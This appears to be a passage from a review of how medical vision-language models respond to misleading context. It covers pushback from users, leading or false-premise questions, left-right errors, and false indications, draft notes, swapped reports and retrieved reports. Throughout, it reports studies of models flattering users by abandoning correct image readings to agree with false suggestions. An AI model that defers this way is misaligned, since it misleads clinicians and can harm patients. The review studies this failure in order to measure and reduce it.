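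Ahmed and colleagues also ran their script on questions that the models had first answered wrongly, so the user was endorsing the model's error. Qwen3-VL-8B still switched to the correct answer on 47% of these questions when the user only argued. Some of its switches away from correct answers elsewhere may therefore reflect a tendency to change its answer when challenged, rather than deference to the user.

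### Testing with true context as well

Paired answers need a paired analysis such as McNemar's test, which sets aside the images that give the same result under both conditions and tests whether the rest split evenly. In the study by Felizzi and colleagues, asking the model whether it was sure overturned eight answers only when the real picture was present and two only when the picture was blank. If the picture made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 11% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the picture mattered. Small subsets are a particular problem for switch-to-wrong rates. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision had only 20 correct reads on MC-CXR, so each one changes the rate by 5 percentage points. Counting switches also ignores how confident the model was in its original answer, so Aranya and Desai (2026), in *To Agree or To Be Right?*, propose a score that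 penalises a model more for abandoning an answer it was confident in.

A model that ignored all accompanying text would have a switch-to-wrong rate of zero on misleading context and would look robust, but it would also gain nothing from a good history. To detect this, a study needs a matched condition in which the context is true. Lee and colleagues pair the rewritten texts with the patient's original indication, the patient's own earlier report and a draft note that agrees with the film. They also test two visual aids, an earlier film and an arrow pointing to the finding. Across all five, the models still switched away from 28.8% of their correct reads on average. Some of the switching under misleading text may therefore come from adding any context at all, so the effect of false context is better judged by comparing the two conditions.

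The true context has to be informative without giving away the answer. The accurate draft note comes from the film's own report, so the 66% average accuracy with it mostly measures whether a model can use an answer it has been given. The original indications may not be informative enough, because Lee and colleagues did not check that each one pointed to X. Some switches may therefore be reasonable responses to a history that fitted the film poorly.

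*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) uses a balanced test for text-only models. In half the cases the persuasion pushes a correct answer toward a wrong one, and in the other half it pushes a wrong answer toward a correct one. A model that never changed its answer would score 50%, as would one that always accepted the persuasion.

A similar test for images could attach the same indication, such as "suspected pneumothorax", to films with and without a pneumothorax. The researcher could then calculate the sensitivity index and the criterion with and without the indication. If the indication appears equally often with both kinds of film, it carries no information, and the best strategy in the test is to ignore it. On a ward, doctors usually have a reason for what they write, so ignoring the indication would discard useful evidence. A study should therefore either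 match the proportion of true indications found in practice or report the results for true and false indications separately.

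## Questions that presuppose a finding or a side

A question can lead a model even when no history, earlier report or opinion comes with it. "Is there a fracture?" leaves both answers open, but "Where is the fracture?" assumes that there is one, which linguists call a presupposition. Any direct answer, such as "near the thumb", confirms the assumption, so a reader who wants to deny it has to reject the question instead of answering it.

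### From naming a finding to assuming one

Suppose a patient has a sore wrist and a normal X-ray. The wordings below leave progressively less room for a denial.

| Wording | What the person asking assumes | Correct reply |
|---|---|---|
| "Is there a fracture?" | Nothing, but the question names a finding | "No fracture is visible." |
| "Is this a fracture, a dislocation or arthritis?" | One of the three is present | "None of these is visible." |
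| "Describe the fracture." | A fracture is present | "No fracture is visible", then a description of the bones |
| "How severe is the fracture?" | A fracture is present and only needs a grade | "No fracture is visible, so there is nothing to grade." |

A model can answer "no" to a yes-or-no question, but the question is still not neutral, because a model with a yes-bias, a tendency to answer "yes" whatever the image shows, will report the finding it names. A list of findings with no "none" option is harder to answer correctly when the image shows none of them, because the right answer is not on the list. If the test accepts only a letter from the list, the model cannot answer correctly.

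The last two wordings both assume a fracture. A request for a description can still be answered by describing normal bones, but every severity grade implies a fracture. If the bones are normal, even a hedged answer of "mild" is a false finding.

The replies use the wording "no fracture is visible" rather than "there is no fracture" because a fracture doesn't always show on an X-ray. A fracture of the scaphoid, a small bone at the base of the thumb, is sometimes invisible on the first X-ray, so a patient who is tender there may need another X-ray or a scan.

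### Asking about a real finding and an absent one

A simple test for yes-bias is to ask about a finding that is present and then about one that is absent. Yan, He and colleagues (2025) did this in *Worse than Random?* with ProbMed, a set of 57,132 questions about 6,303 X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans. For a brain scan with a mass in the right temporal lobe, the model has to say whether the scan shows a mass, and then whether it shows a calcification, which it does not. In another pair of questions, the model has to say whether the mass is in the right temporal lobe, and then whether it is in the right thalamus.

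A model earns credit only if it answers both questions in a pair correctly. The twelve models that Yan and colleagues tested scored 20 to 37 percentage points lower under this rule than on single questions. Part of that drop is expected, because a model that gets 76.3% of single questions right, with unrelated errors, would get both questions in a pair right only about 58.2% of the time (0.763 × 0.763). The last column of the table gives this expected score for four of the models.

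| Model | Single questions right | Both questions right | Expected if errors are unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.3% | 55.6% | 58.2% |
| LLaVA-Med-v1.5 | 68.4% | 40.2% | 46.8% |
| CheXagent | 58.7% | 30.6% | 34.5% |
| LLaVA-v1 | 55.8% | 19.3% | 31.2% |

GPT-4o's score fell little more than the scoring rule alone would lower it. The score of LLaVA-v1, an early open model, fell far more, which happens when a model tends to give the same answer to both questions. On questions about findings, it got both right in only 0.35% of cases. A model that always answered "yes" or always answered "no" would score zero.

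This also bears on the paper's title. GPT-4o got both questions right on 29.3% of findings and 24.1% of positions, below the 35.7% and 36.5% that Yan and colleagues give for random guessing. These scores do not mean that GPT-4o is worse than chance at reading the images, because a tendency to favor one answer can also lower them. Getting both questions right requires giving them different answers. Random guessing does this half the time, but a model that leans toward one answer often gives the same answer to both.

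Models differ in whether they lean toward "yes" or "no". Yan and colleagues found that 59.7% of Gemini Pro's errors about findings came from accepting the absent finding and 39.0% from denying the real one. GPT-4V, an earlier OpenAI model, more often denied the real finding (51.7% of its errors) than accepted the absent one (42.1%). *Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that medical models answered "yes" to an average of 48.7% of yes-or-no questions when given the real image and 30.4% when given a black image instead. Researchers therefore have to measure each model's lean rather than assume that its errors will be invented findings.

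ProbMed includes no neutral question, so it cannot show whether the wording caused an error. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) presents some evidence that yes-bias in general-purpose models comes from excess attention to the system prompt in the later stages of processing, and argues that this mechanism is specific to yes-bias. If so, a remedy for yes-bias might do little to prevent errors on questions like "Where is the fracture?", which cannot be answered "yes".

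### Questions with a false premise

Gu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *MedVH*, tested presupposition more directly. They took multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, such as where the pleural effusion is or how enlarged the heart is, and paired them with X-rays that did not show the finding. The only correct option was "The question contains a clinically incorrect premise". In a separate test, they kept a sound question but replaced the X-ray with an unrelated image, such as a retina, a slide of cells or an X-ray of another part of the body. The correct option was then that the question did not suit the image. Each test had 500 questions.

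| Model | Ordinary questions right | False premises rejected | Wrong images noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 18.6% | 35.6% | 97.8% |
| CheXagent | 54.0% | 18.2% | 15.4% |
| LLM-CXR | 24.4% | 4.6% | 10.4% |
| LLaVA | 36.6% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 3.0% | 0.6% | 2.4% |
| LLaVA-Med | 16.8% | 0.4% | 11.0% |

Four of the six models rejected fewer than 5% of the false premises. Random guessing among four or five options would have rejected 20% to 25%, so these models mostly avoided the option that rejected the question. Gu and colleagues observed this in LLaVA, which ignored that option and chose roughly at random among the rest. MiniGPT-v2's result is uninformative because the model could hardly answer the ordinary questions either.

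CheXagent, a model trained on chest X-rays, answered ordinary questions best but rejected fewer than one in five false premises, such as an effusion that was not there. GPT-4V did better on false premises than on ordinary questions, which is odd, since rejecting the premise requires seeing that the finding is absent. A model that rejected a third of all questions regardless of the film would score about the same on false premises. To rule this out, a researcher would need to offer the option to reject the premise on questions where it is true, and count how often the model chooses it.

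When Gu and colleagues reworded that option as "None of the above", GPT-4V's accuracy fell, while LLaVA's rose markedly because LLaVA tends to choose that phrase.

GPT-4V nearly always noticed when a retinal image replaced a chest film, as a person would, but the other models usually answered as if the film were there. *Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation* suggests that a model's confidence would not drop enough to warn a doctor. On a scale where 0.5 means undecided between "yes" and "no", average confidence was about 0.79 with no image and 0.90 with an unrelated medical image.

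A false premise can also change how a model interprets an image. *PVFH-Bench* (2026), a test built on everyday pictures, includes an image of a folded newspaper and a question about the position of a magazine that is not there. In its written reasoning, the model first describes "a newspaper or a large magazine", then treats the newspaper as the magazine and answers whether it is in the upper or lower part of the picture. It never returns to whether there is a magazine, because the question asks only where the magazine is. On a chest film, a skin fold can leave a line that resembles the edge of a collapsed lung, and a model asked where the pneumothorax is could mistake the fold for one in the same way.

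### Results for newer models

ProbMed and MedVH tested models from 2024 or earlier. *Med-R2* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL, on CT and MRI scans. Its questions had helpful, neutral (or ambiguous), or misleading wording. On abnormality detection, Hulu-Med-14B, an open medical model, was right 96.1% of the time with helpful wording, 92.9% with neutral wording and 65.7% with misleading wording. The smaller Hulu-Med-7B fell from 78.9% with neutral wording to 33.3% with misleading wording.

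When asked to name the lesion, Hulu-Med-14B scored 60.2% with neutral questions, 87.8% with helpful ones and 27.9% with misleading ones. A test that used helpful questions would have greatly overstated the model's ability to recognise lesions.

These gaps reflect more than presupposition, because the misleading questions could contain any kind of distracting information and some helpful ones came with a box drawn on the image. For GPT-5.2, the newest commercial model in the study, the main results are averages over all the wordings, so the effect of wording on its score can't be determined from them. It averaged 49.9% on lesion tasks, against 68.6% for Hulu-Med-14B.

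Newer models also often report false findings without a leading question. *HalluCXR* (2026) analyzes 15,408 outputs from six models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, and reports that five of the models invented findings when interpreting normal chest X-rays. ProbMed, Med-R2 and HalluCXR all use X-rays, CT or MRI, so their error rates may not apply to skin photographs or pathology slides.

### How an image shows left and right

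Which side a finding is on is the clearest case of a premise that the image can settle. A fever makes pneumonia more likely, but hardly anything in a patient's history could be evidence that an effusion seen on the right of the chest is really on the left. If the request names a different side from the one on the film, the reader should report what the film shows and point out the discrepancy.

Radiologists view a chest film as though the patient stood facing them, so the patient's right appears on the viewer's left. CT slices follow the same layout, as though the viewer were looking up from the patient's feet. In a report, "left" means the patient's left.

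The radiographer also places a small L or R on the film to mark the patient's left or right side. This helps readers notice if a person or a program has mirrored the film by mistake. Anatomy provides a second check, since the heart usually points to the patient's left and the liver lies on the right. If the marker and the anatomy don't match, someone may have flipped or mislabelled the film, or the patient may have situs inversus, a rare condition in which the organs are mirrored. The marker may not always reach the model, because the image preparation that Hyland and colleagues describe for MAIRA-1 crops the longer side of the film and could cut off a letter near the edge.

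Occasionally the reader cannot tell from the image alone which side it shows. An unmarked image of a single wrist can be hard to identify as left or right, because a right wrist seen from the front resembles a left wrist seen from the back. If the request mentions the left wrist, that is the best evidence available, and the reader is right to use it.

### Whether models can tell left from right

Wolf, Hillenhagen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Your other Left!* with abdominal CT slices that they flipped and rotated at random. They asked GPT-4o, Llama 3.2, Pixtral and Janus Pro yes-or-no questions, such as whether the liver was to the right of the stomach, and told the models to go by the image and not by anatomy. All four scored about 50%, the level of guessing.

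Wolf and colleagues found that only 50.6% of GPT-4o's left-right answers were correct for the slice, but 75.7% matched where the organs normally lie, so the model was not guessing. When they marked the two structures with letters and asked about the letters instead of the organs, its accuracy rose above 85%. GPT-4o could compare two positions in a picture, but the names of the organs led it to answer from textbook anatomy. Llama 3.2 and Janus Pro also did poorly with markers on a blank white image, so they seem to have had trouble with positions in general.

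In *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) asked newer models to draw a box around a named structure on a scan. Only some of the models confused left and right on chest films, which show the patient's left side on the viewer's right. GPT-5.5's boxes overlapped the correct regions most on average, but across 418 requests only 17.9% of them met the usual standard for a match, in which the area shared by the two boxes is at least half of the total area they cover.

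Stating the display convention in the prompt may correct much of this left-right confusion. For *MedGround* (2026), a model checked whether descriptions that mentioned a side matched the marked regions on chest films. It accepted 88.95% of them, and 97.22% after the prompt reminded it that the patient's right appears on the left of the image. Because these figures are acceptance rates, they could also rise if the model became more lenient.

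A model's preference for one word can look like a failure to see what is in the image. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, answered "left" to 71.0% of left-right questions about everyday pictures, although "left" was correct for only 47.8%. Such a model would seem to accept a user's mistaken "left" and resist a mistaken "right", even if the user had no influence on it.

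### A two-step test for a wrong side

If a model agrees when the user suggests that a right-sided effusion is on the left, it may be unable to tell the sides apart, or it may have read the film correctly and then accepted the user's mistake. A researcher can separate these cases by first having the model read the film without suggesting a side.

1. Collect films with an effusion on one side only, half on the left and half on the right. Give the model each film several times with a neutral question, and keep the films on which it names the correct side every time.
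2. Ask about the effusion on the wrong side, as in "How large is the left effusion?" when the fluid is on the right. Count how often the model accepts that side on the films it read correctly.

The second step gives the switch-to-wrong rate for laterality. A bare reply of "small" should be counted separately, because it neither corrects nor repeats the user's error. The researcher should also ask the same question with the correct side, because otherwise a model that objected to every question would get a perfect score.

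Suppose two models each accept the wrong side on 50 of 100 films when the question presupposes it. With a neutral question, the first model names the wrong side on the same 50 films, and the second does so on only 4. The first model identifies the side no better than chance, and the user's error changed none of its answers. The second switched to the wrong side on 46 of the 96 films it had read correctly, or 48%. Its developer needs to make it more likely to correct a user, whereas the first model still has to learn to identify the side.

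If a model takes "left" to mean the viewer's left, it would agree on nearly every film when the user names the wrong side, because it makes the same mistake. Without the first step, this error would be mistaken for sycophancy. The prompt should therefore specify the patient's left or right, and a careful reply can do the same: "The effusion is on the patient's right, which is the left side of the image."

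A model with better perception is not necessarily better at resisting a misleading user. Aranya and Desai measured how prone six models of similar size were to hallucinate and how well they held a correct answer against a user's objections. Qwen3-VL-8B hallucinated least on their measure but held none of its answers through all three objections. Their experiment did not concern laterality, but it is a reason to score perception and resistance separately.

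### When the text supplies the wrong side

Few published experiments give a medical model the wrong side. In MC-CXR, Lee and colleagues deliberately kept the side unchanged in every text they rewrote, so their results for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash concern false findings and do not show whether these models would accept a false side.

Bhowal and Mahanta (2026) probably ran the closest test, in *Position, Not Provenance*. They had two small open medical models, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma-4B, answer questions from VQA-RAD and explain their reasoning. Another model then changed one detail in the explanation, such as "right" to "left". They gave the edited text back to the medical model with the image, labelled the text as evidence and told the model to trust it. They counted how often the model's answer changed to the one the edited text implied.

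When an edit changed the side, LLaVA-Med followed it in 1 of 29 cases (3.4%) and MedGemma in 10 of 38 (26.3%). Both were much more likely to follow an edit that added or removed a finding, doing so in 42.4% and 71.9% of cases, respectively. Bhowal and Mahanta suspect that the models represent side poorly, although the models could have been relying on the side shown in the image. A model that makes little use of left and right will seem to resist a wrong side. LLaVA-Med's accuracy fits this suspicion, since it answered only 57.2% of the yes-or-no questions correctly before any edit.

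These rates are also weak evidence of how often a user's mistake would mislead these models. The edit reversed whatever side the model had named, so if the model had been wrong, the edit corrected it. With 38 cases, MedGemma's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 42%. LLaVA-Med's rate may be too low because its sample included some either-or questions on which the scoring could not show that the model had followed the edit.

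When Bhowal and Mahanta inserted the edited reasoning as though the model had just written it, with no label, LLaVA-Med followed the changed side in 5 of 29 cases and MedGemma in 18 of 38. A model that begins its answer by repeating a user's mistaken "left effusion" may therefore be more likely to keep the error than one that has only read it in the question.

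## Misleading history, prior reports and draft notes

False information can also reach a model through the patient's record, in a mistaken indication, an outdated report or a faulty draft note, without anyone arguing for it. These documents differ in how closely they relate to the film being read. An indication usually gives a suspicion formed before the film was taken. An earlier report gives a radiologist's reading of a different film, and the reading may have been right at the time. A draft note gives a reading of the same film. A careful reader would treat the suspicion as a reason to look for the condition, the old report as a description of the chest at that time, and the draft as a second opinion to check. A model that repeats a false draft has therefore made a different mistake from one that turns a suspicion into a finding.

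### The same wrong finding in three documents

MC-CXR, the set of chest films with true and rewritten documents, allows a comparison of misleading indications, earlier reports and draft notes because each patient's rewritten versions all suggest the same wrong finding. The 240 cases come from 233 patients. For comparison, Lee and colleagues added two kinds of misleading image: an earlier film from another patient who did have the suggested finding, and an arrow on the current film that points away from the real abnormality. Including all variations, the set has 2,522 items.

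They tested five general open models (InternVL3-8B, Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and Phi-4-multimodal), two open medical models (MedGemma-1.5-4B and NV-Reason-CXR-3B) and three commercial models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash). The table averages results over the ten models and counts only films that a model had read correctly without context.

| Context added to the film | Correct reads lost, true version | Correct reads lost, misleading version | Misleading version: errors that match the suggestion |
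|---|---|---|---|
| Indication | 31.3% | 45.6% | 64.2% |
| Earlier report | 28.1% | 60.9% | 64.7% |
| Draft note | 13.3% | 78.1% | 85.3% |
| Earlier film | 29.2% | 35.7% | 18.0% |
| Arrow | 42.4% | 61.7% | 16.5% |

The false draft note was the most harmful. Models changed nearly four in five of their correct reads, mostly to the finding in the note. With a true note they changed only 13.3%, a gap of about 65 percentage points. The gap between false and true versions is about 33 points for the earlier report and only 14 for the indication.

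The 45.6% figure overstates the effect of the misleading indication. The models also lost 31.3% of their correct reads when given true indications, although some of those indications may have fitted the film poorly. With a misleading indication, the models also gained some correct reads, so their average accuracy on all 240 films fell only from 23.7% to 18.2%, about half the drop that the lost reads alone would have caused. The clearest sign that the false indication led the ten models is that 64.2% of their errors matched the suggestion, compared with about 9% expected from guessing.

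It is uncertain why the draft note had more effect than the other documents. Lee and colleagues suggest that the style of each document may matter, but they did not vary authority, formality or assertiveness separately. The notes were also less likely to include findings other than the suggested one. A second radiologist checked 51 cases and found that all 51 rewritten notes were free of such findings, compared with 37 of the 51 earlier reports. An earlier report also describes an older film, which is a fair reason for a model to discount it that does not apply to a draft note.

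In all ten models, errors matched the suggested finding more often after misleading text than after a misleading picture. Overall, 713 of the 956 errors after misleading text matched it (74.6%), compared with 78 of the 443 errors after a misleading picture (17.6%). Without the draft notes, the share for text was still 65.3%.

The comparison with text is not entirely fair, however. A rewritten report names the wrong finding, whereas an arrow names no disease, and another patient's film can suggest a finding only if the model recognises it. Lee and colleagues did not check whether the models could recognise the findings on these films. A model that overlooked the finding could still have changed its answer because the second film confused it, which would produce the scattered errors they observed.

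### What the commercial models gained and lost

The switch rates leave out the films that a model got wrong on its own, where a true document can help. The next table gives accuracy on all 240 films.

| | Film alone | Indication: true / false | Earlier report: true / false | Draft note: true / false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 30.4% | 37.1% / 27.9% | 41.2% / 15.4% | 70.8% / 10.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21.2% | 31.7% / 20.4% | 35.0% / 11.2% | 66.2% / 11.7% |
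| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28.3% | 30.8% / 25.8% | 34.2% / 21.7% | 68.8% / 10.4% |
| Average of all ten | 23.7% | 29.9% / 18.2% | 33.2% / 13.3% | 66.2% / 9.3% |

Whether a hospital should pass such documents to a model depends on how often they are right. If a share *p* of draft notes is right, GPT-5.5's expected accuracy with a note is

70.8*p* + 10.8(1 − *p*)

Draft notes would raise GPT-5.5's score above the 30.4% it gets on the film alone if they pointed to the right finding more than about 33% of the time. By the same calculation, earlier reports would have to point to the right finding 58% of the time, and indications 27% of the time.

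That mostly reflects how poorly GPT-5.5 read these films by itself. The gain would also be of little use to a doctor who already has the draft, since a model that only repeats it gives no second opinion.

Training on medical images did not prevent the effect. Lee and colleagues point out that a false note reduced accuracy most in the two medical models, by 17.5 points on average, against 15.7 for the commercial models and 12.5 for the general open ones. But the medical models also started with the highest accuracy and kept the largest share of it, about 48%, against 41% for the commercial models and 31% for the general open ones. NV-Reason-CXR-3B, a small Nvidia model for chest films, had the highest accuracy both on the film alone (35.8%) and with every kind of false text.

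The main weakness of MC-CXR is that no model read the films well, so some of the correct reads that a false note overturned were lucky guesses. Excluding the models that scored below 20% on the film alone leaves the gap between text and pictures almost unchanged, at 55.9 points, but the remaining models' correct reads still include lucky guesses.

One radiologist prepared all the cases, and each model answered each item once. Lee and colleagues also ran the commercial models with minimal reasoning effort, so the results may not apply when a model reasons longer and can compare the note with the film. GPT-5.5 switched less often when told to prefer the image in a conflict, so the rates also depend on the instructions. The commercial models date from May 2026 or earlier and do not include, for example, Claude Opus 5.

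### Another patient's text

Restrepo and colleagues made a cruder change, keeping each film but replacing its accompanying text with text from a patient who had the opposite result. They used 1,000 frontal films from MIMIC-CXR, half normal and half abnormal. Each abnormal film showed exactly one of five conditions, such as a pleural effusion or an enlarged heart. Eight models had to answer whether the patient had an abnormality, so guessing would score 50%. The table shows four of the models.

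| Model | Film with its own text | Text alone | Film alone | Film with opposite text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% | 83% | 67% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83% | 83% | 68% | 17% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 81% | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 78% | 78% | 50% | 20% |

The film added nothing to the two commercial models' scores, though both could read films better than chance. If GPT-5 had ignored the film and answered only from the text, its score would have fallen from 83% to 17% after the swap, and it scored 18%. MedGemma-4B seemed to use the film a little. It scored 81% from the text alone and 28% after the swap, compared with the 19% or so it would have scored using only the text.

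Restrepo and colleagues also ran the reverse test, keeping the text and replacing the film with one from the opposite group. GPT-5 scored 82%, compared with 83% originally. This repeats the result of the text swap and isn't separate evidence that changing the film makes no difference, because both swaps pair a film and a text with opposite results. An answer counts as correct here if it agrees with the text, and in the text swap if it agrees with the film. A yes-or-no answer has to agree with one or the other, so the two scores should add up to about 100%, as GPT-5's do (82% and 18%). When the film and the text conflicted, GPT-5's answer matched the text about four times in five.

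The seriousness of that fault depends on what the text contained, which the Methods section describes in two ways. It formally defines the text as the "clinical indication/history", but it also calls each film's text a report of radiological findings and says the swap replaced the history with another patient's report. The scores fit the second description better, because the models were right about 80% of the time from the text alone, and an ordinary indication such as "cough, rule out pneumonia" seldom settles whether a film is abnormal.

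In an earlier study from the same group, *On the Risk of Misleading Reports*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2025) introduced the swapping method and used the radiology reports as the text. They noted that some records gave no clear diagnosis, which could explain why the scores from text alone are well below 100%. The text in the 2026 experiment therefore most likely stated the findings for many patients, though perhaps not for all.

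If so, the fall from 83% to 18% shows that GPT-5 gives more weight to a written report than to the film, even if the report describes another patient's film. It does not show that GPT-5 adopts whatever a referrer suspects. The task also encouraged reliance on the report, because Restrepo and colleagues present it as phenotyping, the assignment of diagnostic codes to a patient's record, which a human coder would normally do from the report. The labels in the answer key were also produced by software from the radiologists' reports.

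GPT-5 arguably chose sensibly when it followed the text over the film. It was right 83% of the time from the text and 67% of the time from the film. If the two are treated as independent evidence, the odds of being right are about 4.9 to 1 for the text and 2 to 1 for the film, so when they disagree and nothing else is known, the text is the better bet by about 2.4 to 1. This reasoning fails when the abnormality is plain, because a large effusion on the film and a report of clear lungs should make a reader suspect that the wrong report was attached. A yes-or-no answer cannot express that suspicion. A prompt telling the models to prioritize the image over the report hardly changed the results.

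The 2025 study extends the pattern to eye imaging. It tested six open models (LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL, Llama 3.2, Janus-Pro, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma) on chest films and on 2,000 laser scans of the back of the eye, which the models checked for glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. Swapping in the clinical notes of a patient with the opposite diagnosis lowered accuracy far more than swapping the scan did. After the swap, the models also often gave wrong answers with high confidence. The gap between the effects of text and image swaps was smaller for LLaVA-Med than for the general models.

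### Old reports added to the current one

A patient's record also contains reports unrelated to the present question. For a second experiment, Restrepo and colleagues used GPT-5 to write five such reports for each patient: a brain MRI, an abdominal CT, a wrist ultrasound, a knee X-ray and an earlier chest X-ray. Each report was dated 3 to 12 months before the current film and had the opposite result, so a patient with an abnormal film had five normal reports. The researchers then added the reports to the prompt one at a time.

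With all five reports, accuracy fell from 86% to 84% for GPT-5 and from 86% to 85% for Gemini 3 Pro. Some open models lost much more. LLaVA-1.5 fell from 79% to 66% and MedGemma 1.5 from 85% to 71%, although the original MedGemma fell only from 84% to 80%. A knee X-ray gives no information about a pleural effusion, so these losses show a clear fault in the models.

The commercial models' steadiness is weaker evidence that they used the film. The prompt included the current text as well as the old reports, and GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro could do as well from the current text alone as from text and film together. They may have kept following the current text and ignored the old reports. Restrepo and colleagues also call all five reports irrelevant, but an earlier chest film is relevant, and a doctor would expect it to show the opposite result in anyone who has recently fallen ill or recovered.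 The results do show that the two commercial models could tell which report was current, at least when the prompt labelled and dated the reports.

### When software chooses the text

In these experiments a researcher put the wrong text in the prompt, but in a hospital a retrieval system could do so without anyone noticing. Such a system searches stored documents and copies the best matches into the model's prompt. It may retrieve the patient's own file, or find other patients with similar films and use their reports as examples. In both cases it selects text for relevance without checking whether the text is true of the current film.

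*When Retrieval Hurts* (Idoko, Olabisi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether giving a model reports from other patients induces findings in its report on a new film. For each of 100 films, a search program represented the film as a list of numbers and found the three most similar films in a pool of 400, excluding films of the same patient. LLaVA-1.5-7B then wrote a report on the new film with the three retrieved reports in its prompt. The study repeated the test with no retrieved reports and with deliberately mismatched ones. It counted a finding as induced by retrieval if the finding appeared in the model's report and in a retrieved report but not in the radiologist's report on the new film.

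With ordinary retrieval, 76 of the 100 reports contained at least one induced finding, and with mismatched reports 98 did. Some overlap would occur by chance, because three full reports mention many findings. To measure this, Idoko and colleagues compared the reports the model wrote from the film alone with the retrieved reports it had never received. The two shared a false finding in only 18% of cases.

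Much of the effect was verbatim copying. Of the reports written with ordinary retrieval, 95% contained a run of eight or more words that matched a retrieved report exactly and did not occur in the radiologist's report. The median length of the longest copied run was 17 words. The copied passages included the position of a catheter tip, a large thyroid goitre "as seen on prior CT" and an absent right breast, all from other patients.

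The same copying also made retrieval helpful. Idoko and colleagues scored each report with F1, which combines the share of reported findings that are right with the share of real findings that the model reported. Ordinary retrieval raised the score from 0.20 to 0.40, and mismatched reports cut it to 0.04. A developer who tested only with well-matched reports would see an improvement and might miss the false findings.

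Patients with normal films were the most exposed, and 24 of the 28 received at least one report describing an abnormality. Idoko and colleagues attribute this to the search program, which matches films on anatomy and on how the radiographer took them more than on disease. The mix of films in the pool probably contributed too. If the pool was like the 100 test films, only 28% of it was normal, and three reports drawn at random would all be normal about 2% of the time (0.28 × 0.28 × 0.28). The program returned three normal reports for 4 of the 28 patients (14%), which is better than chance, and the result would probably have been better still with more normal films in the pool.

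LLaVA-1.5 is an old general model that did no better than chance on film alone in the test by Restrepo and colleagues, which probably made it rely more on the reports. Idoko and colleagues did not test a newer or specialised model, so their 76% is a poor guide to current products. MC-CXR suggests that newer models also follow ready-made findings, but each of its cases contains only one written document, about the same patient.

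An old report retrieved from the patient's own file may mislead even if it is accurate. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (2026) includes the prompt of a tool that drafts follow-up reports from the complete previous report and the radiologist's notes on what has changed. The prompt instructs the model to carry over stable findings but avoid copying long passages.

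In such a design, a mistake in the old report can pass into the new one unless the radiologist's notes correct it. A finding that has cleared can also carry over if the radiologist forgets to say so. The prompt guards against one such error by requiring the model to leave a placeholder when the notes have no date, because the date of the old examination would certainly be wrong.

### Reports written with and without the clinical record

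Withholding the record would prevent these errors, but the main drawback, described in *A Review of Longitudinal Radiology Report Generation* (2025), is that a model without earlier studies cannot accurately describe what has changed. *TALON* (2026), a system that weighs each earlier examination by its relevance to the current film, outperformed the previous best method on MIMIC-CXR, and its scores rose further when more earlier examinations were available.

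A model that is not given the patient's record may also invent earlier scans, because it can learn from radiologists' reports to mention them. *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* (2025) reports that models trained without the clinical record mention comparisons even for patients who have never had an earlier scan. This error can occur without any misleading text, so removing the record from the prompt would not prevent it.

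Genuine text can also make a report worse if it does not match the images the model has received. *CCD* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2025) tested LLaVA-Med v1.5 on writing reports for MIMIC-CXR films, first from a single frontal film and then with sections of the patient's real report added. These included the indication, the history and the comparison section, which lists earlier films that the radiologist consulted but the model did not have. The table gives the model's F1 score, from 0 to 100, for five findings.

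| Finding | Film alone | With indication | With history | With comparison | With all sections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis (partly collapsed lung) | 43.1 | 37.5 | 38.1 | 31.3 | 22.2 |
| Enlarged heart | 7.5 | 14.4 | 12.6 | 6.3 | 11.5 |
| Consolidation | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 9.4 |
| Edema (fluid in the lungs) | 11.6 | 15.1 | 12.5 | 2.7 | 19.2 |
| Pleural effusion | 54.2 | 48.4 | 52.3 | 41.8 | 43.2 |

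The indication nearly doubled the score for an enlarged heart and raised the score for edema, but lowered the scores for atelectasis and effusion. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a history often mentions heart disease, which helps the model report it, but that attention to the text can make the model miss subtle signs on the film. The comparison section lowered all five scores. It refers to films the model could not see, so the model could not check what it wrote about them.

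The experiment is limited evidence of suggestibility. An F1 score can fall because the model invents findings or because it misses real ones, and the table does not separate the two. Zhang and colleagues also did not test an unrelated passage of similar length, so part of the drop may come from adding any text to the prompt. LLaVA-Med also performed poorly on these films to begin with.

In *Utility of Multimodal Large Language Models in Analyzing Chest X-ray*, Kim, Cho and Yoon (2024) approached the same question by having models write the summary that ends a radiology report from a findings section with 20%, 50% or 80% of its text removed. When also given the X-ray, OpenFlamingo, an early open model, did better than its text-only version only at the 80% level.

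None of these experiments gives a report-writing model a plausible but false indication and counts the false findings in its free text. MC-CXR comes closest, but it records only the letter of the model's answer, so it cannot show whether a model that switched to "pneumothorax" would write a full report describing air that is not there or one that only mentions the referrer's suspicion.

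## Confident opinions and disagreement from the user

A false indication or draft note reaches a model as part of a file, and nobody in the conversation argues for it. A user who believes that a film shows a pneumothorax may well argue for that finding. If the user gives this opinion with the question, the model reads it before answering. If the user gives it as pushback, the model has to keep or replace an answer it has already given.

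### An opinion that comes with the question

Dietrich and colleagues (2026) gave ten language models 400 questions in the style of the American radiology board examination, half of them text only and half with an image. Each question had four options, one of them correct, and the models answered it under a neutral prompt and three biased prompts.

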